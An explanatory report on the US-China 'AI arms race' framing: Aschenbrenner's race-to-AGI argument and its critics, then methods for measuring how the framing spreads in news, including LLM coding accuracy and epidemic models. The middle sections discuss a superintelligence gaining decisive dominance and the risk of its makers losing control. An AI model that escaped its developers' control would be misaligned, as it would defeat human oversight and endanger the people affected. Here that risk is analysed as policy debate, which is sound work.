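# How the AI arms race story spreads, and whether rival framings can displace it

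## What is the AI arms race story?

The AI arms race story is the widespread claim that the United States and China are competing to build the most advanced AI, and that one of them will get there first and hold a commanding position over the other. The phrase began partly as a warning. In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter saying that a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. By 2020 the US Air Force's acquisition chief was speaking of a "digital arms race with China" to warn against falling behind. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) cites both examples and notes that critics and proponents of military AI had each made the term a catchphrase.

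Researchers who study political language would call the arms race story a framing, which is a way of presenting a subject that picks out what the problem is, who is involved and what to do about it. The race framing presents AI development as a contest between countries or companies in which one side's gain is another's loss. The same facts can also be described in other ways. Depending on who is describing it, a new Chinese model can be a threat, a cheap product or a piece of published research. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, used a broader definition when it searched news articles for what it called the competition frame. It counted any race between two or more actors, so a "battle for talent" qualified alongside an "arms race".

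In the most ambitious version of the story, the race to AGI, the finish line is artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the prize is lasting dominance. AGI is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence would go further. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests it could be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or field mice.

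### Four things "AI race" can mean

In a military arms race, states build up weapons against each other, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before the First World War and the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear missiles. Observers could follow those contests by counting ships and warheads.

In a race to AGI, states compete to be the first to develop a single invention. The race doesn't require a weapons programme, at least until the end, and it is the only one of the four contests in which finishing a few months behind might mean losing everything.

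AI companies compete commercially every day. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, regards the making of AI tools as largely a business competition, best measured by revenue and market share. American companies compete with one another as much as with Chinese ones, and Chinese companies also compete with each other for customers. The Internet Governance Project (2026) points out that when people retell this as a national race, the contestants become whole countries instead of firms seeking profits.

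The last contest is over adoption, and the winner is the country whose AI the most people and businesses use. David Sacks said as White House AI czar that America wins if 80 percent of the world runs on American technology and loses if 80 percent runs on Chinese technology. A country can do well in this contest without having the best model. Kyle Chan's *China is running multiple AI races*, published by Brookings, reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in cumulative downloads on platforms such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, largely because Chinese firms give them away. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* calls this kind of contest a platform race and likens it to a game that never ends.

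In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre quote Sacks's test but divide the competition differently, into five races. They separate adoption at home from adoption abroad, and add a "race to the bottom" on safety that neither country should want to win. However one counts the races, evidence about one is poor evidence about the others. China's lead in downloads does not show that its army is ahead, nor does a better American chatbot show that American factories use AI well. Speakers often switch from one meaning of "race" to another within a single argument, usually to whichever sounds most urgent.

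### The race to AGI as a chain of claims

The race-to-AGI story is an argument in five steps:

1. AGI is near.
2. Once it exists, far more capable systems will follow suddenly.
3. The first state to have them gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.
4. China is trying to get there first, or soon will be.
5. So the United States must hurry.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made one of the fullest cases for this chain in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays published in June 2024. Lawfare noted that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the thesis. His argument still deserves to be considered on its own terms, because much of the later debate responds to it.

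For the first step, the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI* projects existing trends forward. Developers had been using about three times as much computing power each year to train leading models, and better algorithms had been adding roughly as much again. Developers were also getting more out of finished models, for instance by giving them tools. Aschenbrenner calculated that four more years of these trends would increase effective computing power 100,000-fold. That would repeat the jump from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, which he compares to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. He therefore thought it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

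The second step is that such models would then improve AI itself. In *From AGI to Superintelligence* he estimates that the computer chips of 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, and he expects the models to fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He accepts that they would run short of computing power for experiments, which he calls probably the most important bottleneck, but he finds it hard to believe that this would stop so large a workforce from speeding up progress tenfold.

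In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner bases the military claim on an analogy with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in. The American-led coalition, with weapons perhaps 20 to 30 years more advanced, beat it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. Aschenbrenner argues that if superintelligence compressed a century of military invention into less than ten years, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thinks such a lead would be decisive even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find hidden submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could make thousands of interceptors.

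He wrote that China would start racing once its leaders understood what AGI meant, not that it was already doing so. He thought it could then catch up quickly by building power stations faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithms or finished models from poorly guarded laboratories.

His conclusion is more careful than the slogans that resemble it, because he wants the lead partly for safety. He argues that a country two months ahead of its rival would not dare to pause, while one with a two-year lead could spend six months checking that it could control its systems. He dismisses an early treaty as too easy to break. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. But a country that broke an AI treaty and reached superintelligence a few months early might gain everything.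 He would offer China a deal only once America was clearly going to win, with shared benefits and a promise of non-interference in exchange for common safety rules. In *Parting Thoughts* he grants that he has almost certainly got important parts of the story wrong.

### What falls if a link fails

If AGI is decades away, governments have time to test systems and negotiate, so the urgency disappears even if the rest of the chain is true. That timeline has become harder to defend. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, put even odds on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have shortened quickly since then. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few researchers say it is already here. If those researchers are right, the story has a different problem, because AGI arrived and no country took over the world. Its defenders would have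 to say that the race is to superintelligence instead.

If progress beyond AGI turns out to be gradual, there is no winner-take-all prize. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that military advantage is relative, so rivals with their own projects could keep roughly level, or could see the danger coming and interfere. A lead would still be valuable, much as it is in any other big industry. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) say they think gradual progress is more likely. They expect diminishing returns, with hardware, industrial capacity and electricity limiting even an AI that improves itself. They also argue that a leader's advances spread to its rivals. OpenAI kept quiet about its methods when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Graylin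 estimates the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months.

These facts count against a comfortable American lead, but they do not refute Aschenbrenner. He agrees that secrets leak, which is why he wants the laboratories locked down, and he holds that a lead of months could be decisive during a fast enough takeoff. The disagreement is about how fast AI can improve AI and how fast rivals can copy the results. Today's gap between models is some evidence of how fast rivals can copy, but it is very little evidence of how fast AI can improve AI.

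The third link can fail even if superintelligence arrives overnight. A lead gives the winner dominance over a nuclear power only if it cancels that rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Specialists disagree about whether it could. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned papers, treats the effect of AGI on the nuclear balance as an open question. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Arbel and Tokson observe that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked and so are hard to hack. Nobody can test any of this, since both the attack and the defence involve technology that does not exist. Arbel and Tokson also argue that to make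 a temporary lead permanent, the leader would have to conquer its rival, wreck its capacity for AI research or threaten it with annihilation, which the word "winning" tends to obscure. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal is gentler, though it relies on China negotiating because it knows it has lost.

Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence. If that is right, and no rival is close behind, the United States has no defensive reason to hurry. It could use its lead to work on safety, which is what Aschenbrenner says a lead is for. His fear of theft would remain, but it is a reason to guard models well rather than to build them faster.

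The conclusion may not follow even if all four premises hold. Katzke and Futerman grant the premises for the sake of argument, then argue that they count against racing. If superintelligence could defeat any army, China and Russia would have good reason to attack American data centres before the project was complete. A system that powerful could also threaten the country that built it if its makers lost control. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on these assumptions, states face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer that nobody race and will race only if it expects the other to. A prisoner's dilemma is bleaker because each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Which dilemma states actually face depends heavily on verification. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from ordinary commercial AI, while Aschenbrenner thinks a secret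 dash would be too tempting for any agreement to last. The choice between racing and restraint seems to depend on who is right about this, and a reader could accept every forecast in *Situational Awareness* and still favour either option.

### Is "arms race" the right term?

Most scholars who have considered whether AI competition is an arms race say it is not. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that they tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race. The main reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile, and most of what companies do with it has nothing to do with fighting.

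Scharre also tests the arms race label against military spending. He uses a 1979 definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, who reserved the term for two or more rival nations whose military spending grows abnormally fast because of their rivalry. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation normal; in an arms race, it exceeds 10 percent and can reach 25. One estimate put American military spending on AI research in 2020 at $5 billion, or about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. Scharre concluded that this was far too little to count as an arms race. In a later interview with Rodriguez, when the share was roughly 1 percent, he described the US-China contest as a competition over adoption.

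Those numbers are out of date. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.5 trillion, 42 percent more than the year before. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), the request included $54.6 billion for a single office working on autonomous systems, which had received $225.9 million the previous year. The office's share is about 3.6 percent of the total request. This does not prove an arms race in Wallace's sense, which requires a second country whose spending is surging in response. The money has also only been requested, and DefenseScoop (2026) reports that officials described a similar sum, $53.6 billion, as covering drone platforms and logistics as well as autonomy. But the 2020 figure is no longer a sound reason to dismiss the term.

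But Scharre also argues that a technology with many uses can still start an arms race in one of them, and Hatz finds that scholars also agree on this. Scharre gives the example of speed. If one army lets machines decide faster than people can, its opponents may feel forced to do the same, until commanders on both sides have lost control of the fighting and neither side has gained an advantage. Automated trading has already set off sudden stock market crashes in a similar way, but markets have regulators who can halt trading, while armies do not. Scharre calls the wider situation a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe.

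The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology is weaker against the race-to-AGI story, which never depended on AI being a weapon. Industrial machinery was not a weapon either. Scharre recounts that Europe made about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods in 1790 and 62 percent in 1900, and that by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land. A general-purpose technology can evidently lead to domination, but this took more than a century, and the gains went to a group of countries that put the machines to use. That fits a contest over adoption much better than a race to one invention.

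Lewis, at CEPA, wants an entirely new vocabulary. Critics of the race framing have proposed three main alternatives. The cooperation framing presents advanced AI as a shared danger or a shared good that rival states must manage together. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a Bennett School of Public Policy collection of essays against the zero-sum view, leans toward this framing. The safety-as-capability framing keeps the competition but treats safe and reliable AI as part of what makes a country or company competitive. Arbel and Tokson take this approach when they propose that America lead on reliability. The diffusion framing defines success as the wide adoption of a country's technology, with no single finish line. A writer quoted by the Lowy Institute describes this as wanting to "win the AI future" instead of the AI race.

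## How can the spread of a story be measured?

To find out whether the race framing spreads, a researcher first needs a list of the texts that contain it, with their dates. The list makes it possible to test whether the framing grew as a contagious story would, or whether one speaker picked it up from another. Mistakes in identifying the texts carry over into these tests.

### Finding the framing in text

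The simplest method is a keyword query, such as a search for articles that contain both "AI" and "arms race". Keyword queries are easy to run and repeat, but they miss articles that describe a race in other words ("Beijing is closing the gap") and include articles that mention the arms race only to mock it. It is also hard to decide which articles are about AI. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, searched 12 English-language news organisations for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and got 48,201 articles, including false matches such as "Air India". They then had a language model name each article's three main topics and kept the 8,924 articles where AI was one of them. The race framing's measured share of AI coverage could therefore vary widely depending on which total a researcher divides by.

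A trained classifier learns from examples instead. In *RheFrameDetect*, Ghosh and Loustaunau (2021) built one for what CSET calls the competition frame, using about 19,000 articles from 2012 to 2019 that CSET supplied. Human annotators marked which articles discussed AI, which of those contained the frame, and the exact words that expressed it. The software turned each article into a list of numbers representing its content, then learned which lists went with the frame. Because CSET defined competition broadly, the annotators' examples include a remark that Amazon was far ahead of everybody else in AI, and a report on a contest in which robots had to climb out of a car. A study of the race between the United States and China would need to give annotators narrower instructions.

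A classifier's precision is the share of the texts it flags that contain the framing, and its recall is the share of texts with the framing that it flags. On whole articles, one version of the system had a precision of 54 percent and a recall of 24 percent. Another version, working from the same numerical summaries, had a precision of 17 percent and a recall of 67 percent. About 7 percent of the AI articles contained the framing, but counting flags would have given about 3 percent with the first version and 26 percent with the second.

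The system did much better on single paragraphs, with 76 percent precision and 87 percent recall. However, Ghosh and Loustaunau tested it on paragraphs from articles that annotators had already found to contain the frame. In normal use, the system examines an article's paragraphs only if the article passes the much weaker first test.

### Checking the human coders

A classifier also depends on the human judgments it learns from. Ghosh and Loustaunau had annotators code a tenth of the articles twice, independently, and the two sets of labels agreed 97 percent of the time. But the frame appeared in only about one article in 15, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two people who each picked one article in 15 at random would agree about 87.6 percent of the time: both would say "no" 87.1 percent of the time (14/15 × 14/15) and both would say "yes" 0.4 percent of the time.

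Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 when they always agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Corrected for chance, the agreement between the coders is (0.97 − 0.876) / (1 − 0.876), or about 0.76, assuming both find the frame equally often. Many researchers treat anything above 0.6 as reasonably reliable, so 0.76 is a good result, though less impressive than the uncorrected 97 percent.

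Coders agreed on 87 percent of paragraphs, but 13 paragraphs lacked the frame for each one that had it, so the same calculation gives a kappa of about 0.02, hardly better than chance. The labels were probably better than that, since no classifier could have learned to match such unreliable labels so well. The paragraphs that two people coded may have been more evenly split between the two labels than the full set was, but Ghosh and Loustaunau report only raw agreement, so a reader cannot tell.

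### Language models as coders

Researchers now often skip the training and give a language model the same codebook, or written instructions, that a human coder would get. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) is one of the broadest recent tests. Nakamura, Tan and Yean, who are doctoral students in political science, classified 100 texts from each of 14 published studies, as did each of 13 models. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) focuses on news framing and compares models with two human coders on seven ways in which American outlets presented the 2022 mpox epidemic. For *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (2026), Sobhy had three models label French headlines, then compared their labels with those of two people who had not seen the models' labels.

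The scores below are kappas or, for Nakamura and colleagues, Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that also corrects for chance.

| Task | People with people | Models with people |
|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues, seven tasks with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64, leaving out the oldest model |
| Nakamura and colleagues, seven tasks with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44, leaving out the oldest model |
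| Kunjar and colleagues, mpox framings | 0.57 at first, 0.84 after discussion | 0.63 for Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Sobhy, threat framing in headlines | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Good models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, at least before the people discuss their disagreements. The mpox coders did better than the model after they had discussed theirs and coded the articles again, whereas Nakamura and colleagues deliberately skipped that discussion. A trained team may therefore still do better than a model, although Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025 and newer models may have narrowed the gap. Clear instructions help both people and models a lot. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one vague codebook, agreement among the three of them rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too.

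The mpox framing closest to the race framing concerned whether countries should cooperate or put their own interests first. It was one of the hardest to code. The human coders scored 0.39 at first and later reached 0.71, while Claude scored 0.51. These scores are rough because only about ten of the 100 test articles contained this framing.

A model can agree well with human coders and still produce an inaccurate count. Sobhy's models did well on threat framing by kappa, which excluded headlines on which the two human coders disagreed. The models caught 86 percent of the threatening headlines, but only 42 percent of the headlines they flagged were threatening, so a simple count would have been about twice the true figure. Models might also overcount the race framing, since many articles describe China's progress in alarming terms without describing a race.

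Some of the most impressive accuracy figures come from easy material. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, found that the best cheap models agreed with the reference labels 97 to 99 percent of the time. But the texts were invented social media posts, and Haman kept only those on which three leading models had already given the same label. Consistency between runs is also weak evidence of accuracy, because a model can repeat the same mistake. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) reports kappas of 0.87 to 0.995 between repeated runs of the same model, higher than the agreement between the study's human coders.

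These errors can change a study's conclusions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 2,361 hypotheses with labels from 18 models and compared the results with those from the original human labels. Even the strongest models tested led to the wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time, and for classifying frames the risk exceeded 65 percent in some set-ups. Today's models are stronger, but accuracy explained only a small part of the risk. The risk was greatest for results close to the threshold of statistical significance. If a study finds that the race framing's share of coverage has tripled, the result is probably safe, but a rise from 10 to 11 percent could come from labelling errors.

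The best protection against a model's errors is for people to code a random sample from every period and every kind of source. If a model misreads Chinese state media more often than American newspapers, it will create a false difference between them. It would also help to record separately who is racing, where the finish line is and what the winner gets. Otherwise a battle for customers and a race to AGI would be counted as the same story. *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse* (Otmakhova and Frermann, 2025) broke climate news into narrative parts in this way, and noted that automated methods had mostly overlooked them.

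### Stories as epidemics

With a reliable count over time, a researcher can ask whether the framing grows like a disease. Shiller (2017), in *Narrative Economics*, proposed studying popular stories with equations that Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927 to describe epidemics. The equations divide a population of N people into S, who have not picked up the story, I, who are telling it, and R, who have lost interest:

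- dS/dt = −cSI
- dI/dt = cSI − rI
- dR/dt = rI

The contagion rate c describes how readily a meeting between a teller and a new listener produces another teller, and the recovery rate r describes how quickly tellers stop. If S people have not yet picked up the story, a teller recruits cS new tellers per unit of time and continues for 1/r on average. At the start, S is almost the whole population, N, so one teller produces about cN/r others. This is the story's reproduction number, and the story takes off only if the number is above 1. In Shiller's example, with 100 people, c = 0.005 and r = 0.05, the reproduction number is 10, and nearly everyone eventually picks up the story. A reproduction number of about 1.4 would be enough to reach half of them.

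The number of tellers rises, peaks and falls even though c and r never change. A story can fade because it has run out of new listeners, so a fall in mentions does not show that anyone has refuted it.

Shiller illustrates this with the Laffer curve, the idea that cutting high tax rates can increase tax revenue. The economist Arthur Laffer is supposed to have drawn it on a restaurant napkin in 1974, but the story only spread widely in 1978, when the journalist Jude Wanniski published a colourful account of the dinner. Newspaper mentions peaked in 1981 and then fell for years, roughly as the equations predict. But Ronald Reagan had won the presidency in 1980 promising tax cuts, which gave newspapers another reason to mention the curve. Shiller admits that economists cannot easily rule out that events drive stories, rather than stories driving events. A rise and fall in mentions is consistent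 with contagion, but also with a subject being in the news for a while.

Better measurement requires data about people as well as articles, because article counts record only some of the tellers, usually those with a platform, and none of the people who heard the story and ignored it. Shiller and John Pound once surveyed investors to estimate how interest in particular stocks spreads. *An Epidemiological Model of Stock Investors*, a computer notebook based on their work, lists infection rates from 3.7 to 20.7 a year and recovery rates from 1.4 to 3.7. Because these ranges are so wide, applying one story's rates to another would be unwise.

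### Simple and complex contagion

These equations describe simple contagion, in which one encounter can be enough. Shiller notes that a person may need many encounters, but in the model this happens only by chance, as when it takes several rolls of a die to get a six. In complex contagion, people take up an idea only after hearing it from several sources, because each source makes it more credible or safer to repeat. An official might ignore one think tank that talks about an AI race, then adopt the phrase once colleagues, newspapers and a senator are all using it.

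Suppose it takes two tellers to win over a third person. If i is the share of people telling the story, new tellers appear at a rate proportional to i²(1 − i), while tellers drop out at a rate proportional to i. If the recruitment constant is five times the dropout constant, the story shrinks whenever fewer than about 28 percent of people tell it. Above that level, it grows until about 72 percent do. Simple contagion has no such threshold, so a single teller can start an epidemic.

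If the race framing spreads by complex contagion, governments and large companies have an advantage because they can put a message in many places at once. The framing would also be hard to displace, because a rival would need to reach a critical mass before it could grow without help. To test whether the framing spreads this way, a researcher would have to know which sources each person had heard it from, and check whether the chance of adopting it jumps after the second or third source.

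### Can a rival story replace it?

People can also stop telling a story and take it up again later, which seems realistic for a framing that has been around for a decade. Shiller describes a version of the model in which people gradually become susceptible again after they stop. The arithmetic is easiest if they become susceptible again immediately.

Suppose the race framing has a reproduction number of 3, meaning that each teller would produce three others if no one else were telling the story yet. As the story spreads, fewer people are left to take it up, and it stops growing when each teller produces exactly one replacement. That happens when two-thirds of people are telling the story and one-third are not, since 3 × 1/3 = 1.

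A rival story with a reproduction number of 2 would, on its own, spread to half the population. But if nobody can hold both stories, and people who tell the race story do not switch directly, the rival can gain tellers only from the third of the population who don't tell the race story. Each of its tellers would then produce about 0.67 new ones (2 × 1/3), so the rival would die out. It could succeed only if its reproduction number rose above 3 or the race story's fell below 2.

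If people can hold both stories, the whole population is open to the rival, which spreads whenever its reproduction number is above 1. With a reproduction number of 2, it reaches half the population, while two-thirds still tell the race story. If the two spread independently, a third of people tell both. Someone who counted only the rival would see it grow from nothing to half the population and might wrongly conclude that it had displaced the race story, which is as common as before. A study of displacement therefore has to count both stories and how often they appear together. "Safety requires that we win" counts as an appearance of both, and is a case of absorption.

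Reality is probably between these extremes. In this example, the rival can spread if people who already tell the race story are more than a quarter as receptive to the rival as everyone else is. The numbers are invented, and real people do not mix evenly, but the example shows why it matters whether two framings are compatible. Framings can also help each other spread. *One pathogen does not an epidemic make* (2025) reviews research on how the spread of diseases, beliefs and stories can affect the spread of others. Shiller points out that a new story can remind people of a dormant one, so a campaign against the AI race might keep people talking about it.

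### Working out who led whom

Epidemic models describe a whole population. To find out whether one speaker influenced another, researchers can use phrase tracking, in which they choose a distinctive expression and record every dated appearance. David Sacks's 80 percent test for winning would be a good candidate, but "AI race" would not, because thousands of people could have come up with it independently.

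Text reuse software searches for long runs of matching words, for example between a company's policy submission and a later government plan, without needing a phrase chosen in advance. A long match is strong evidence of copying, although both documents may have copied a third. The software will usually miss an idea that has been reworded. Cleaning the data can also remove evidence of spread. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, removed 4,827 complete or near duplicates before they measured how coverage had changed. That was sensible for their purpose, but a study of spread would have needed those copies. Sobhy kept identical headlines from different outlets because syndicated stories are part of what the press publishes.

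In a lead-lag test, a researcher might try to predict this week's share of race-framed newspaper articles from the shares in previous weeks. If adding counts of past race-framed speeches in Congress improves the prediction, the speeches lead the newspapers. Economists call this Granger causality, but it only shows that one series helps to predict another. *Narratives in economics* (2021) describes a case where stories about job losses appeared in survey answers first and reached newspapers and social media later. But they reached the news as official employment figures came out, so journalists may have been following the figures rather than the public.

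Self-exciting point processes, which seismologists use to model aftershocks, work with the exact time of each article. In these models the rate at which an outlet publishes race-framed articles has two parts:

rate now = background rate + extra from each earlier article, fading with time

The model estimates how many further articles each article triggers, whether in the same outlet or another. If the average is 0.6, an article prompted by an outside event leads to 0.6 more, which lead to 0.36 more, and so on, for a total of 2.5 articles including the first. Earlier coverage therefore triggers 60 percent of the articles. This average resembles a reproduction number, but it describes the spread of a story already in circulation rather than one that nobody has heard.

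### When a shared shock looks like contagion

All of these timing methods have trouble with big news. Ryazanov and colleagues collected articles from 18 popular news sites and found that attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after ChatGPT's release, though they do not claim to have shown that the release caused the changes in language they observed. Such a surge in attention can make almost any AI framing look contagious, because the number of race-framed articles could rise fivefold even while their share of AI coverage fell by half.

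Outlets that react to the same event can appear to influence each other. Suppose a company releases an impressive model, and a newspaper calls it a new stage of the AI race the next day, a magazine two weeks later, and a think tank after a month. A lead-lag test on many such releases would show the newspaper leading the think tank, even if nobody at the think tank reads it. In a self-exciting model with a constant background rate, the burst of articles would look like imitation. DeepSeek's release in January 2025 gave American and Chinese commentators the same event to react to, so similar language on both sides is weak evidence that either borrowed from the other.

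One remedy is to let the background rate jump on the dates of known releases. This helps, but researchers will not know about every shock, and outlets with similar habits may react to the same event in similar ways. Piper and Pearman found that AI articles in North American outlets were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson than those elsewhere. After they accounted for the more negative tone of the North American articles, the gap fell to 5.0 points. Their comparison set of articles on other subjects showed the same negativity, so much of the gap seems to come from a habit of North American journalism rather than an attitude to AI. A study of the race framing also needs a comparison set, because some outlets present many subjects as contests.

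A stronger design compares outlets that were equally exposed to the event but not to the suspected source. Suppose a news agency sends out a story describing a model release as a race. Before the release, 8 percent of AI articles use the race framing at both subscribing and non-subscribing newspapers. Afterwards, 20 percent do at subscribers and 14 percent at the others. The release would account for six points of the 12-point rise among subscribers and the agency's story for the other six, provided that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the story. That assumption is much safer if exposure was a matter of chance, for instance because a technical fault cut off some subscribers. Researchers could also run an experiment in which they offer a briefing to randomly chosen journalists and compare their later articles with those of journalists who were not offered one.

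Repeated mistakes also help trace a story's spread. If a speech contains a wrong statistic about Chinese AI spending and a newspaper prints the same wrong number, the newspaper cannot have got it from the model release.

### Which methods have researchers applied to the AI race?

CSET's counts and Ghosh and Loustaunau's classifier apply detection methods directly to the AI race. The classifier was trained on articles published before 2020, when far fewer people were talking about AGI. Newer studies of AI coverage mostly measure related topics. Piper and Pearman study the lessons that articles draw, and Ryazanov and colleagues look at danger and at language that makes AI sound human. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) comes closer. It combines 57 interviews with an analysis of millions of news articles and social media posts, and finds that whether to slow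 down or speed up AI development was central to one of three main debates. It discusses how people compete to promote their preferred framings, but its topic models group texts by subject and do not show who influenced whom.

The methods for measuring spread seem to have hardly been used on the AI race story. No prominent study has estimated a reproduction number for the race framing, tested whether it spreads by simple or complex contagion, or fitted a self-exciting model to it. There also appear to be no prominent studies that apply lead-lag tests, systematic phrase tracking or text-reuse analysis to it, although smaller ones may exist. Text reuse would be the easiest to start with, because many of the speeches, company submissions and government plans are public.

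For now, narrative contagion is only a hypothesis about the AI race. The evidence for it is of older kinds, such as dated statements, citations, and people who carried the argument from one job to another. Such evidence can show convincingly that one official got the idea from one report, but not how much of the framing's growth happened this way and how much came from many people reacting separately to the same news.

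## How common is the race framing in the news?

The best counts of the race framing in the news come from two CSET studies, which cover articles only through the end of 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT. Both measure what CSET calls the competition frame, which includes rivalry between companies as well as between countries. Researchers have since learned a lot about how journalists write about AI, but very little about how often they describe it as a race.

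### The first count

For *Mainframes* (2020), CSET searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs. The number of articles using the competition frame grew between 2012 and 2019, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. CSET took the decline in share as a sign that reporting on AI had become more varied and sophisticated.

CSET also recorded why each article used the frame. Most used it to explain the state of the world, but a growing share used it to argue for change or to criticise the frame itself. These two uses were more common in Defense One, which runs opinion pieces alongside news, than in Reuters. In the United States, the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department most often used the frame to argue for change. Abroad, the French and Russian governments did so most often. Because the total includes articles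 that criticise the frame, a rise can partly reflect growing criticism.

### A much larger count

Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, ran a keyword search on 7.9 million articles from 325 US news sources and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They looked for four frames: competition, killer robots (weapons that choose their own targets), a world without work (AI replaces human labour) and an economic gold rush (AI creates enormous wealth). Only 3,207 of the articles that mentioned AI, or 2.6 percent, used any of the four.

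| Frame | Uses, 2012 to 2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year the share peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

An article that uses two frames is counted once for each. In 2020 the competition frame appeared about as often as the other three combined, but only a little over 1 percent of that year's AI articles used it. Many of the rest were plain business reporting. This is consistent with a review cited in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. In that review, Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors looked at 30 studies and found that most research describes AI coverage as largely positive and economic in focus.

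Readers came across the competition frame more and more often, but it grew at about the same speed as AI coverage and was not replacing other ways of writing about AI. In 2020 it was used 728 times, which was 43 percent of its uses in nine years. If those uses were 1.3 percent of that year's AI articles, there were about 56,000 such articles, or roughly 45 percent of the nine-year total. The frame's share in the previous eight years combined works out at about 1.4 percent.

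Web search counts are even more misleading. *Yellow Techno-Peril*, an article in *Big Data & Society*, quotes a 2018 essay which reported that Google results for "AI arms race" had risen from fewer than 300 before 2016 to more than 50,000 by the time of writing. In the same period, the competition frame's share of AI articles was falling from its peak.

### What the search caught and missed

The search flagged an article if "AI" appeared within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race", "battle", "rivalry" or "Sputnik". It could therefore flag an article about a school "AI competition" and would miss articles that described a race in other words. Imbrie and colleagues checked 250 articles from their collection and found only six that the search seemed to have missed.

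If 2.4 percent of the roughly 122,000 unflagged articles used one of the four frames, the search missed about 2,900 such articles, almost as many as it found. Because the sample was small, the number missed could plausibly be from about 1,100 to 6,300, and the six articles found in the sample are too few to show how many of those were about competition. If the search missed 6,300 articles and all of them were about competition, that frame's share over the nine years would be about 6.4 percent. A reasonable estimate for the years before 2021 is therefore between 1 and 7 percent, depending on how much the search missed.

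Press releases also affect the figures. PR Newswire, which distributes company announcements, used the competition frame 380 times, more than any other source, but it also published far more about AI than the others. The last column below estimates how often each source used the frame, based on the rounded shares that Imbrie and colleagues give.

| Source | Share of all AI articles | Competition uses | Killer robots uses | Competition uses per 100 AI articles |
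|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR Newswire | 28% | 380 | 27 | 1.1 |
| PRWeb | 10% | 99 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Business Wire | 5% | 30 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Forbes | 6% | 230 | 43 | about 3 |
| The New York Times | 3% | 105 | 121 | about 3 |

The three press release services account for 43 percent of the AI articles but only 30 percent of the uses of the competition frame. Without them, the frame's share of AI articles over the whole period rises from about 1.4 to 1.7 percent.

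The competition frame also mixes company rivalry with state rivalry, which is a more serious problem for anyone interested in the race between the United States and China. In articles with this frame, AI companies made up 36 percent of all mentions of organisations, US government bodies 17 percent and foreign governments 1.4 percent. Google was mentioned most often. These figures do not show that most of the articles were about business, because an article can describe national rivalry without naming a government body. But some clearly were about business, and Imbrie and colleagues left separating the two kinds of rivalry to future research.

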